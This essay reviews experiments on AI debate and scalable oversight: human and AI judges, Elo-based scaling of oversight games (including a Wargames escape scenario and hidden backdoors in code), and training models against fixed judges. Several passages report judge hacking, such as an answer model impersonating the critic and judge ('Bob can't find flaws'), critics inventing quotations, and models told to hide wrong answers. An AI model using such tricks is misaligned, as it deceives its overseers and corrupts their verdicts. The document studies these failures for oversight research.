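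The instructions may have lowered the models' scores too. Before the debate, the models only had to say which statement was correct. For the verdict afterwards, they were told to use only their earlier answer and the debaters' arguments, and not to "rely on general knowledge". A model that knew about Concorde from its training was supposed to set that knowledge aside. The paper prints no other verdict prompt for a single judge of a debate, so the models without an implanted belief presumably received this one. People were told not to look anything up, but they were free to use what they remembered. Rerunning the experiment without the instruction about general knowledge would show how much of the models' losses, if any, came from it.

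### Beliefs implanted by a prompt

Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with a belief written into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to make the models more like the human participants. Each model judged every debate twice, once as a believer in the true general statement and once as a believer in the false one. With these prompts, all five proprietary models started between 50% and 54%.

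With this lower starting point, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022). Both gains are close to the 10 points people gained across the three groups. The other three models changed by less than two points. So debate can help some AI judges on these claims when they have room to improve, which counts against the headline.

Individual judges with a false belief varied widely around the averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. The small models showed no significant gain under any method of implanting beliefs, including one that altered their internal activations. With the belief in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 63.1% to 43.8%.

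However, beliefs assigned by a prompt don't closely match human ones. The models' specific answers matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time before the debate, compared with 67% for people. The prompt also told the model to respond "authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions", while the verdict prompt allowed it to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction, and one that changed its answer may have dropped the role and returned to what it already knew. The researchers acknowledge that the two instructions conflict. This conflict makes both the gains and the failures in this condition weak evidence about how a model revises its own beliefs.

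### What "weaker" means in this experiment

Carro and colleagues call the judges weaker because the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, ranks above them on public leaderboards. They report how many of the 100 claims each judge got right before the debate, but not how many the debater did. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 93% of the claims, so Opus 4.5 may have known little about them that this judge did not. The researchers accept that the gap between the debater and the judges was narrow for the proprietary models and may have been too narrow for debate to help.

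That makes these models poor evidence about weak judges. Gemma, Llama and Qwen are much weaker than the debater on any ordinary measure, and the title fits them best. However, only Gemma had a significant loss when no belief was implanted.

The results do not track the size of the gap either. The researchers presume the gap was widest for people, who gained. The small models also faced a wide gap and did worse, while GPT-5.2 gained across a narrow one. Carro and colleagues see a resemblance to DeepMind's 2024 results, in which debate seemed to work best at an intermediate gap, but they call this interpretation tentative. Irving and Askell proposed in 2019 that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, an idea that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses. Such a minimum would explain Gemma's failure better than the gap does,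 since a judge swayed mainly by speech order will struggle with debaters of any strength.

Another explanation, from Carro and colleagues, is that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Many of the participants had probably never read about mirror molecules or exascale computers, whereas the relevant facts were probably in the models' training data. For people, then, the experiment resembles the tests with a hidden text. The same explanation would account for AI judges' large gains from debates about stories they could not read. If this is right, the contrast in the title depends more on whether judges already have the facts than on whether they are people or models.

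### Claims about COVID-19

Carro and colleagues based part of their design on *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which used a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Its judges assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued either as both debaters or as a single consultant assigned to one side. It could cite web pages that the judges did not see, with accurate sources for the true side and misinformation for the false side. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

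Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. With a consultant, the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while that of sceptical judges rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. After a debate, accuracy was 71.1% in the mainstream group and 69.0% in the sceptical group. In a later version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues added human judgments of claims about climate change, and debate's lead over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points.

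The damage from consultancy came from dishonest consultants. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of judges kept their answer. Consultancy also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, while debate made it a better one.

The way the judges were chosen weakens the comparison between the two protocols. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then invited 51 of the 68 judges back for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and the judges' earlier practice could account for part of debate's 10-point lead. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debates is less affected, though careful readers may also learn more from a debate than others would.

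The study is a weaker test of whether debate overcomes false beliefs than its subject suggests, because the judges' general views hardly affected their initial answers. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptical judges 62.0%. An opinion about masks or vaccines is little help in judging, for example, the claim that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. In Carro and colleagues' debate group, by contrast, people with true and false general beliefs started more than 40 points apart.

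The AI judges did about as well as people on the COVID-19 claims. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so only Qwen was a weaker judge. GPT-4o judges given the background and beliefs of real participants were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew those details.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 19 points higher with debate than with assigned consultancy in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, but in Carro and colleagues' study it did worse after a debate than it had alone. These results are compatible because the baselines differ. Qwen scored only about 52% with a consultant, which left debate a low score to improve on. The debaters in the COVID-19 study also had sources to cite, unlike those in Carro and colleagues' study.

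In both studies, human judges improved by 7 to 16 points after a debate and gained nothing on average from an assigned consultant. Earlier experiments with human debaters and hidden stories had suggested the same pattern. The two studies' results for AI judges differ, and the studies measured those judges against different baselines.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

A stand-in for human judges should respond to debates as people do, and a similar average score does not establish that. Rahman and colleagues had models judge the same claims as people, under the same protocols. In debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, and the two gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time. These figures imply that when a person was wrong, GPT-4o was also wrong slightly less than half the time. Some of this disagreement is noise, because two people would not always agree either.

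The difference between human and AI judges matters most in training, where models can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, known as judge hacking. If an AI judge replaces people but has different weaknesses, training may produce arguments that fool the AI judge but not people, and experimenters could overlook arguments that would fool people. Arnesen and colleagues saw something similar with two models, when consultants trained against one judge learned tricks that worked less well on another.

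Human and AI judges also differ in their confidence. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment became more confident after a debate, and keeping only the verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less confident after debates. When it judged in panels with an implanted belief, its confidence depended more on whether its answer fitted that belief than on whether the answer was right. A rule for deciding which human verdicts to trust could fail badly if researchers tuned it on such a model.

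Debate's failure with a small AI judge is therefore weak evidence that it would fail with people, and its success doesn't guarantee that it would work with them. Researchers who want to use a model in place of people should first have both judge a sample of the same debates, then compare which answers each changes and in which direction. They could also choose claims about events after the model's training data ends, so that the model, like a person, wouldn't know the facts. Or they could fine-tune the model on human verdicts, as Arnesen and colleagues did with their judge.

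An AI judge used for training does not need to resemble a person, so the small models' losses are a direct warning to developers who plan to use one. The effect of speech order is easy to check. Running each debate in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes would have exposed Gemma's problem without an answer key.

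## Experiments that vary the size of the gap

The experiment by Carro and colleagues could not show how debate's effect changes as the gap between debater and judge grows. Measuring this requires many pairs of models and a common scale. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) built such a scale using 14 models and four games. In each game, an overseer tries to stop an opponent from winning.

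### Two ratings for each model

In the party game Mafia, the overseers are five villagers trying to identify a sixth player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the overseer judges two copies of a model that argue for opposite answers over three rounds. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program in which the opponent has hidden a flaw. In Wargames, a role-play, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it, while a third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

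The researchers had the models play both roles against one another. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, since a good debater may be a poor judge. The formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters predicts the overseer's win rate from the difference between the two ratings alone. If the overseer is rated 1,000 and the opponent 1,400, the overseer's predicted win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)), which is 1/11, or about 9%. An overseer who trails by 200 points should win 24% of the time.

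Engels and colleagues measured general capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. The scores ranged from 1,103 for Llama-3.2-3B to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o. A 400-point gap on this scale does not necessarily produce a 400-point gap within a game, because the gap within a game depends on how much general capability helps a model play each role.

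### Where the curves rise and where they flatten

The researchers expected a model's rating in a game to follow a line with two bends. Below some level of general capability g₁, a model can't play properly and its rating stays at a low plateau. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises by α points for each extra point of general capability g:

rating = low plateau + α(g − g₁)

Above g₂, the model already plays as well as anyone can, and the rating flattens again.

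The first test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed both plateaus. Once a model finds the winning strategy, being more capable doesn't help it further.

For the four oversight games, the researchers compared a straight line with versions that flatten at one end or both. They chose among these using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a curve for each extra parameter. The table describes the chosen curves and gives the estimated success rate for an overseer 400 Arena points below its opponent.

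| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Opponent's rating as capability rises | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The flat line for debaters doesn't show that judges can resist a highly persuasive liar. The same model argues both sides, so a more capable model strengthens both the honest and the dishonest side, and the two improvements may cancel out.

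The Debate row shows results for TruthfulQA. Engels and colleagues found similar curves on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, but on BoolQ the judges' ratings were also mostly flat. The rules and models were the same, so the benefit of a stronger judge seems to depend on the questions. However, the evidence is limited because each set had only 20 questions.

The line for opponents in Backdoor Code is steep mostly because more capable models were better at producing a hidden flaw that worked at all. Overseers caught the working flaws just as often when the opponent was more capable, so a wider gap in this game mostly meant an opponent that was better at programming rather than at deceiving its overseer.

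### Success at a 400-point gap

At a gap of 400 points, success rates in the four games range from 9.4% to 51.7%, so the gap alone does not determine the outcome. Debate and Wargames have similar slopes, with overseers improving and opponents staying roughly level, yet their success rates are at opposite ends of the ranking. This difference must come largely from how much the rules favour each side.

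A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing and doesn't make debate the safest of the four methods. Engels and colleagues make this point and add that random players almost never win the other games, but that seems wrong for Mafia. If every vote removes a random player, the villagers catch the culprit 38% of the time when the game opens with a vote, and 47% when it opens with an elimination. An estimate of 13.5% would mean that villagers do worse against a much stronger opponent than they would by voting at random. That could happen if the opponent is good at turning them against one another, but the straight line used for the estimate may also be unreliable when extended this far.

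The widest gap between any two of the models was 274 points, so all four estimates for 400 points are extrapolations. They also assume that no curve flattens outside the range the researchers tested, although the curve for the counting game flattened at both ends.

### Two ways to widen a gap

The straight-line fits have a consequence for every experiment on capability gaps. Let g be the overseer's general capability and d the gap, so that the opponent's capability is g + d. Let m be the slope of the overseer's line and k the slope of the opponent's. The overseer's lead in game ratings is then:

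lead = constant + (m − k) × g − k × d

The constant reflects how much the game favours the overseer. If the two slopes are equal, the middle term disappears and, within one game, only the gap matters. If the opponent's line is flat, as in Debate, k is zero and the overseer's capability matters instead of the gap.

Suppose that an overseer's rating in the game rises by one point for each Arena point, that the opponent's rating in the game is the same whatever its Arena score, and that the two are evenly matched when the overseer's Arena score is 1,200. An overseer at 1,200 then wins half its games against an opponent at either 1,300 or 1,600. An overseer at 1,000 wins 24% of its games against either opponent.

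Widening the gap by 200 points can therefore have no effect or a large one, depending on which model the experimenter changes. Google DeepMind's 2024 test mainly changed the judge, and the Debate curves suggest that much of the difference between its results came from the judge's own ability rather than the gap.

### Splitting a wide gap into smaller ones

Engels and colleagues also allow oversight in stages when they calculate the success rates at 400 points. In this process, which they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage.

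In one of their examples, the final opponent leads the first overseer by 500 points in general capability and 300 points in the game, and both lines have a slope of 1. With one stage, the overseer wins 15% of the time. With two stages, each opponent leads its overseer by 50 game points, so each stage succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three stages, the chance that all of them succeed falls to 16%.

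Dividing the gap into stages helps most when the game favours overseers. In a game that is very hard for opponents, the best number of stages approaches the gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. If an opponent would beat an equally capable overseer, a single stage works best, because extra stages only add chances to fail.

The calculation assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won, and that failure at one stage doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The experiments covered only single stages, using models following instructions to deceive.

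### Three judges for the same disagreements

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the judge and kept the stronger models fixed. They gave two strong models, called "consultants", the same hard multiple-choice questions and used only the questions that exactly one consultant answered correctly.

In the debates, each consultant defended its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative alternative, disagreement resolution, each consultant listed the points where the two disagreed, decided whose argument was better on each, and then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns, and the judge ruled on their final positions. Across two pairs of consultants, three sets of questions and two weak judges, accuracy averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with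 debate.

The researchers studied judge strength by pairing the same two consultants, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with each of three judges: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones.

Jiang and colleagues ranked the judges separately on each set of questions by their accuracy without help, so the "weakest" judge isn't always the same model. GPT-4o mini ranked below Gemma on two sets and above it on the third. On GPQA, one of the two got 31 of 126 questions right and the other got 33, so the ranking could easily have gone the other way.

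The pattern is clearer when the results are grouped by judge. Disagreement resolution led debate by an average of 7.3 points with Gemma and 1.3 with GPT-4o mini. If the published figures are plain averages over the three sets, debate must have led by about 9 points with GPT-4. These results support the researchers' conclusion that weaker judges benefit more from cooperation, but they come from only three judges and one pair of consultants.

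This analysis leaves out the other pair of consultants, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, because the judges' unaided accuracy hardly varied on that pair's questions. The table shows judge accuracy with that pair on two sets where Gemma and GPT-4o mini were equally accurate alone.

| Questions | Judge | Alone | After debate | After disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4o mini | 22.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
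| GPQA | Gemma-3-4B | 22.8% | 46.8% | 74.3% |
| SuperGPQA | GPT-4o mini | 18.1% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| SuperGPQA | Gemma-3-4B | 18.1% | 46.2% | 66.7% |

On GPQA, the two judges were equally far behind the consultants in unaided accuracy, but GPT-4o mini was 22 points better than the other at judging debates. That advantage disappeared on SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. A judge's unaided accuracy on a set of questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it can follow a debate about them.

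The judge mattered much less in disagreement resolution. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The advantage of cooperation therefore shrinks mainly because stronger judges benefit more from debates.

It also means the judge was hardly overseeing anything. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and a judge who accepts whatever they agree on offers no protection if they aren't. Even honest consultants often settled on the wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, judges scored only about 38% after GPT-4o and Claude had tried to resolve their disagreement, whereas picking at random between the two original answers would have scored 50%.

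For this pair, simpler methods did better overall than disagreement resolution, which averaged 56.5%. Having the judge read separate arguments from the two consultants averaged 59.3%, and always taking Claude's answer averaged 64.4%. In the other pair, disagreement resolution averaged 67.6%, slightly better than the 64.9% that Kimi, the stronger consultant, averaged alone.

### A gap made with a calculator

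In the 2025 experiment on school mathematics by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, the Claude 3.5 debaters argued both with and without a calculator, while the judge never had one. In principle, giving the debaters a calculator widens the gap without changing the questions, the models or the text they can read.

The calculator probably made little difference here. The researchers had a model write the wrong answers and told it to prefer conceptual errors, such as subtracting the wrong quantity, because debaters with calculators would rarely add two numbers incorrectly. A calculator does little to expose such errors. The main results also combine debaters with and without calculators, so they don't show the calculator's effect.

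The researchers call their measure of how much better honesty pays than lying the agent score difference. The version with logarithms becomes infinite if a judge gives an answer zero probability, so for their results they used squared errors instead. Their formula then simplifies to:

agent score difference = 2 × (p − q)

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model argues for it, and q is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after a model argues for that. The scale runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, direct answering 1.24, and assigned consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. In direct answering and simultaneous debate, p and q add up to 1, so these scores can be converted into the average probability the judge assigned to the right answer, which was about 81% when the judge answered alone and 85% after a simultaneous debate.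 The difference between debate and direct answering was much smaller than the difference between debate and consultancy.

The researchers measured a debater's capability by the score it could expect from the judge if it usually, but not always, argued for the higher-scoring answer. By this measure, honesty had a larger advantage among more persuasive debaters. This is weak evidence of a trend because there were only five debaters, and some of the relationship could result from calculating both measures from the same judge's probabilities. For consultancy, the direction of the trend depended on whether the judge or the consultant spoke first.

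### What a single number leaves out

Arena scores reflect which replies people prefer, and a model can gain votes through tone or formatting without becoming a better judge. Engels and colleagues suspect this explains why some weaker models departed from the expected curve in the counting game. Capability scores also don't measure whether a model will play its assigned role. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers dropped it from that game.

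Measuring the gap on the task itself avoids some of these problems. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic-judge gap was a better guide to which pairs gained from debate than the difference in how many problems the models could solve. But the same two models may have a different critic-judge gap on programming problems than on puzzles, so developers would have to measure it for each kind of work.

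Using a stronger consultant widens the gap between consultant and judge, but the effect can differ between judges on the same task. Rahman and colleagues paired a stronger judge, GPT-4o, and a weaker one, Qwen2.5-7B, with stronger and weaker consultants on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. GPT-4o judged more accurately with the stronger consultant than with the weaker one, while Qwen2.5-7B was about equally swayed by both.

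## Training a stronger model against a fixed weaker judge

Most of the judges described so far graded answers from models that had not learned from the judges' verdicts. During training, a model's answers change in response to the judge, so the judge's error rate on ordinary answers poorly predicts its error rate later in training.

An invented example shows why. At the start, 60% of a model's answers are right, 39% contain ordinary mistakes, and 1% contain an unusual mistake that the judge never notices. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 20% of those with ordinary mistakes, and all of those with the unusual one. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

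| Rounds of training | Right answers | Ordinary mistakes | Unusual mistake | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 90% |
| 40 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 95% |
| 60 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 99% |

The judge never changes, but it accepts 22% of wrong answers at the start and practically all of them at the end. Accuracy rises at first because ordinary mistakes disappear, then falls as the unusual one spreads. The share of accepted answers rises throughout, so a developer without an answer key would see only steady progress. In a blog post about their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model strongly optimised against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit that source's flaws unless something else in training prevents it.

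The mistakes that spread can look ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with other models as judges. One problem was to find how many pictures three children drew altogether. The answer model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model almost five times as large, gave this answer a score of 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

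### A frozen judge for competition mathematics

Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout. It can solve about 66% of the problems itself, and the answer model soon passed that level in training. The researchers trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

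In the simplest protocol, the answer model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the second, a critic reads the solution and writes a critique before the judge decides. In the third, the answer model also rebuts the critique. For comparison, the researchers trained one model with an answer key in place of the judge. In the other runs, they used the key only to measure results.

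The judge reads each transcript eight times and votes independently each time. If r is the share of votes in favour of the answer model, the rewards are:

answer model's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight votes favour the answer model, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, so the critic gains from every rejection, even when the answer is right. This is more adversarial than the setup Elasky and colleagues tested, in which the critic could agree without losing anything. A rebuttal receives the same reward as the solution it defends.

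A single model plays both roles, with different prompts and reasoning that neither the judge nor the other side can see. To train it, the software picks one turn at random, has the model write several versions, and plays each through to a verdict. With one critique, about half of the training goes into solutions and half into critiques. Critiques and rebuttals have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the model loses reward in proportion to any excess.

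After training, the developer keeps only the model's first answer. The critic matters only for its effect on that answer, so Kenton and colleagues don't require it to be honest. They compare it to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the truth.

### What happened to the judge

Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, which Kenton and colleagues use to measure judge hacking, fell steadily.

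One answer from late in training shows what the model had learned. In the problem, nine letters reach a secretary during the day in numerical order. Each goes on top of a pile, and the secretary always types the top letter. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The answer model noted that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but it assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore k + 2 possible orders, and the correct total is 704.

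In much of the rest of the answer, the model commented on the answer's quality. The prompt had told the model to expect a critic named Bob, but this protocol had no critic, so the model wrote Bob's verdict itself: "Bob can't find flaws." It also wrote remarks in the judge's voice and called the problem an "easy win". The judge went through the same reasoning and accepted 128. This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

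With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The answer model no longer used the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

In one debate, the answer model had to find the smallest possible value of E × (8 − E), where E is a sum of ratios of three positive numbers. It found that E had to be at least about 3.62 and used that value. The critic objected that no three positive numbers give that value of E, so the minimum was impossible. The judge confirmed this after a long calculation and rejected the answer. The model's answer was 15.86 and the true minimum is 15.97, so a judge could hardly have spotted the mistake from the size of the answer.

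Learning to score well with the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. When the reward came from the answer key, the model earned much more on the training problems than on the test problems. This gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge, and the contrast between the two reward sources was stronger when the model trained on a fifth of the data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model may need only a few questions to learn a way of exploiting its judge's weaknesses that works on others too.

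Two simpler remedies made hacking worse. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the answer model write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster.

### Recovering 45% of the gap

The headline figure of the study comes from the highest accuracy each method reached on the test problems.

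| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The answer key serves as an approximate ceiling. The share of the gap recovered is the critic's gain divided by the gain from using the key:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

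The critic therefore added about two percentage points. This is a large share of the gap partly because the ceiling was less than five points away. The share is also sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single run. If the true peak with the answer key were 75.9%, the same two points would be about two thirds of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that training with a critic has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident. They counted answers to the same question as independent evidence, although an easy question tends to produce several right answers.

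Comparing peaks also understates how much the critic helps in practice. The researchers used the answer key to find each peak, but a developer would not have one on tasks that really need a judge. The developer could therefore easily train past the peak, which lowers accuracy substantially only when there is no critic. The researchers consider the stability that the critic provides more important than the two-point difference between the peaks.

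Part of the stability could come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to solutions, so the answer model had probably changed less after the same number of steps. Running the protocol without a critic at the lower rate and for longer would show how much slower training contributes. Slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak or why the answer model stopped impersonating the judge.

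### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. They kept the answer model and the problems the same. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge sooner than it had hacked the original one. Adding a critic made the verdicts more reliable and the answers more accurate, and following the critic with a rebuttal improved both further.

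With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy under the original judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the original judge, a rebuttal had not helped, apparently because a critique was already enough to keep that judge reliable. The rebuttal's benefit under the weakened judge differs from the results without training, where later speeches rarely changed anything. It is also some of the better evidence that a protocol's value depends on the judge's strength, since only the judge changed.

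The transcripts are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. Under the weakened judge, the critic mostly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the answer model had misread the problem. Most of its valid objections concerned copying errors. The rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal. This may be because the answer model could point out made-up quotations that a judge limited to 50 words might not check.

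The researchers also told the answer model to give wrong answers and hide the error. At first it did so, though it sometimes revealed the instruction by writing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to that of the ordinary runs, with or without a critic. In one run with the weakened judge, the researchers told both the answer model and the critic to mislead. Accuracy still recovered, although the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a deceptive habit from earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction in a prompt.

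### Critics can hack the judge too

All these results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the blog post by Kenton and colleagues. The critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, which has to withstand any attack. Kenton and colleagues now expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

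The 150-word limit may be too short for explaining a subtle error. It also did not make the critic honest. One of the prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded with any prompt, because conceding earned no reward. Instead, it pointed out steps the solution had actually skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem.

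The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its initial judgment too rarely. Elasky and colleagues had proposed that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In training, such a critic also has to learn to communicate what it knows, and attacking every solution may be easier to learn.

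### Qwen debaters on an easier task

A smaller experiment from around the same time produced the opposite result for the judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another copy of the Qwen model as the judge. They compared training with no critic, with a single critique, and with a longer exchange in which the answer model replied and the critic responded. They also trained one model with an answer key.

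Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, final accuracy for both protocols with a critic was higher than for training without a critic and lower than for training with the answer key, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, accuracy did not differ clearly between the protocols.

In the longer exchange, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge changed in the same direction, but more slowly. The critics had learned to condemn every solution emphatically, often for falling short of a complete proof. Some first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in their final speech, when the answer model could no longer reply.

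A model can learn from a judge that rejects most of its right answers, as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for eight answers to the same question. If the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers still earn more than average, so the model learns to produce more of them.

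The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to AIME; the model starts just below 66% | MATH; nearly saturated at the start |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or answer model if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Accuracy without a critic | Peaks, then falls | Rises |
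| Judge's verdicts with a critic | Stay reliable | Reject more right answers |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and that judging the solutions was correspondingly easy. They think this is why the other team limited the model to 768 tokens per turn, which artificially weakened it. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reach an answer within the limit.

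The ease of the task explains the results under the Qwen judge well. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, so its rewards nearly matched the answer key's with or without a critic, and the protocols had little room to differ. An equally capable judge might have needed help on harder problems, so these results don't show that critics help only across a wide capability gap.

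The length of the critiques seems to explain the critics' spurious attacks better than the easiness of the task does, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of behaviour on harder problems until they imposed a word limit. Having the last word probably helped the critics, but it can't have been enough on its own, because the critic also spoke last in the main Gemini runs, where the judge stayed reliable.

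The Qwen results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic. Their longer exchange added both a rebuttal from the answer model and another attack from the critic, so it can't show the effect of the rebuttal alone.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead of training runs, which are expensive and make it hard to tell which part of a protocol is responsible for the result. Best-of-N selection can apply pressure to the answer model and the critic separately. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts per question, at a cost of roughly $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each transcript by answering "yes" or "no", and the probability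 it gave to "yes" was the score.

From these scores, they could calculate the effect of selection without generating anything new. If someone draws n answers at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability of ending up with the answer ranked k-th from the bottom is:

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above k, and the second is the probability that every draw ranks below it. With 50 answers and 10 draws, the top answer wins 18% of the time and one of the top ten wins 89% of the time. The same formula with the ranking reversed selects the critiques that lower a solution's score the most. The researchers applied it to the critiques first, then selected solutions by the scores that remained.

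Without a critic, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on ARC-AGI puzzles, with the same judge and answer model. Adding an ordinary critique generally raised accuracy, and it reduced the accuracy lost to selection on programming problems and on formal proofs in the language Lean. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable further difference on any of the three tasks.

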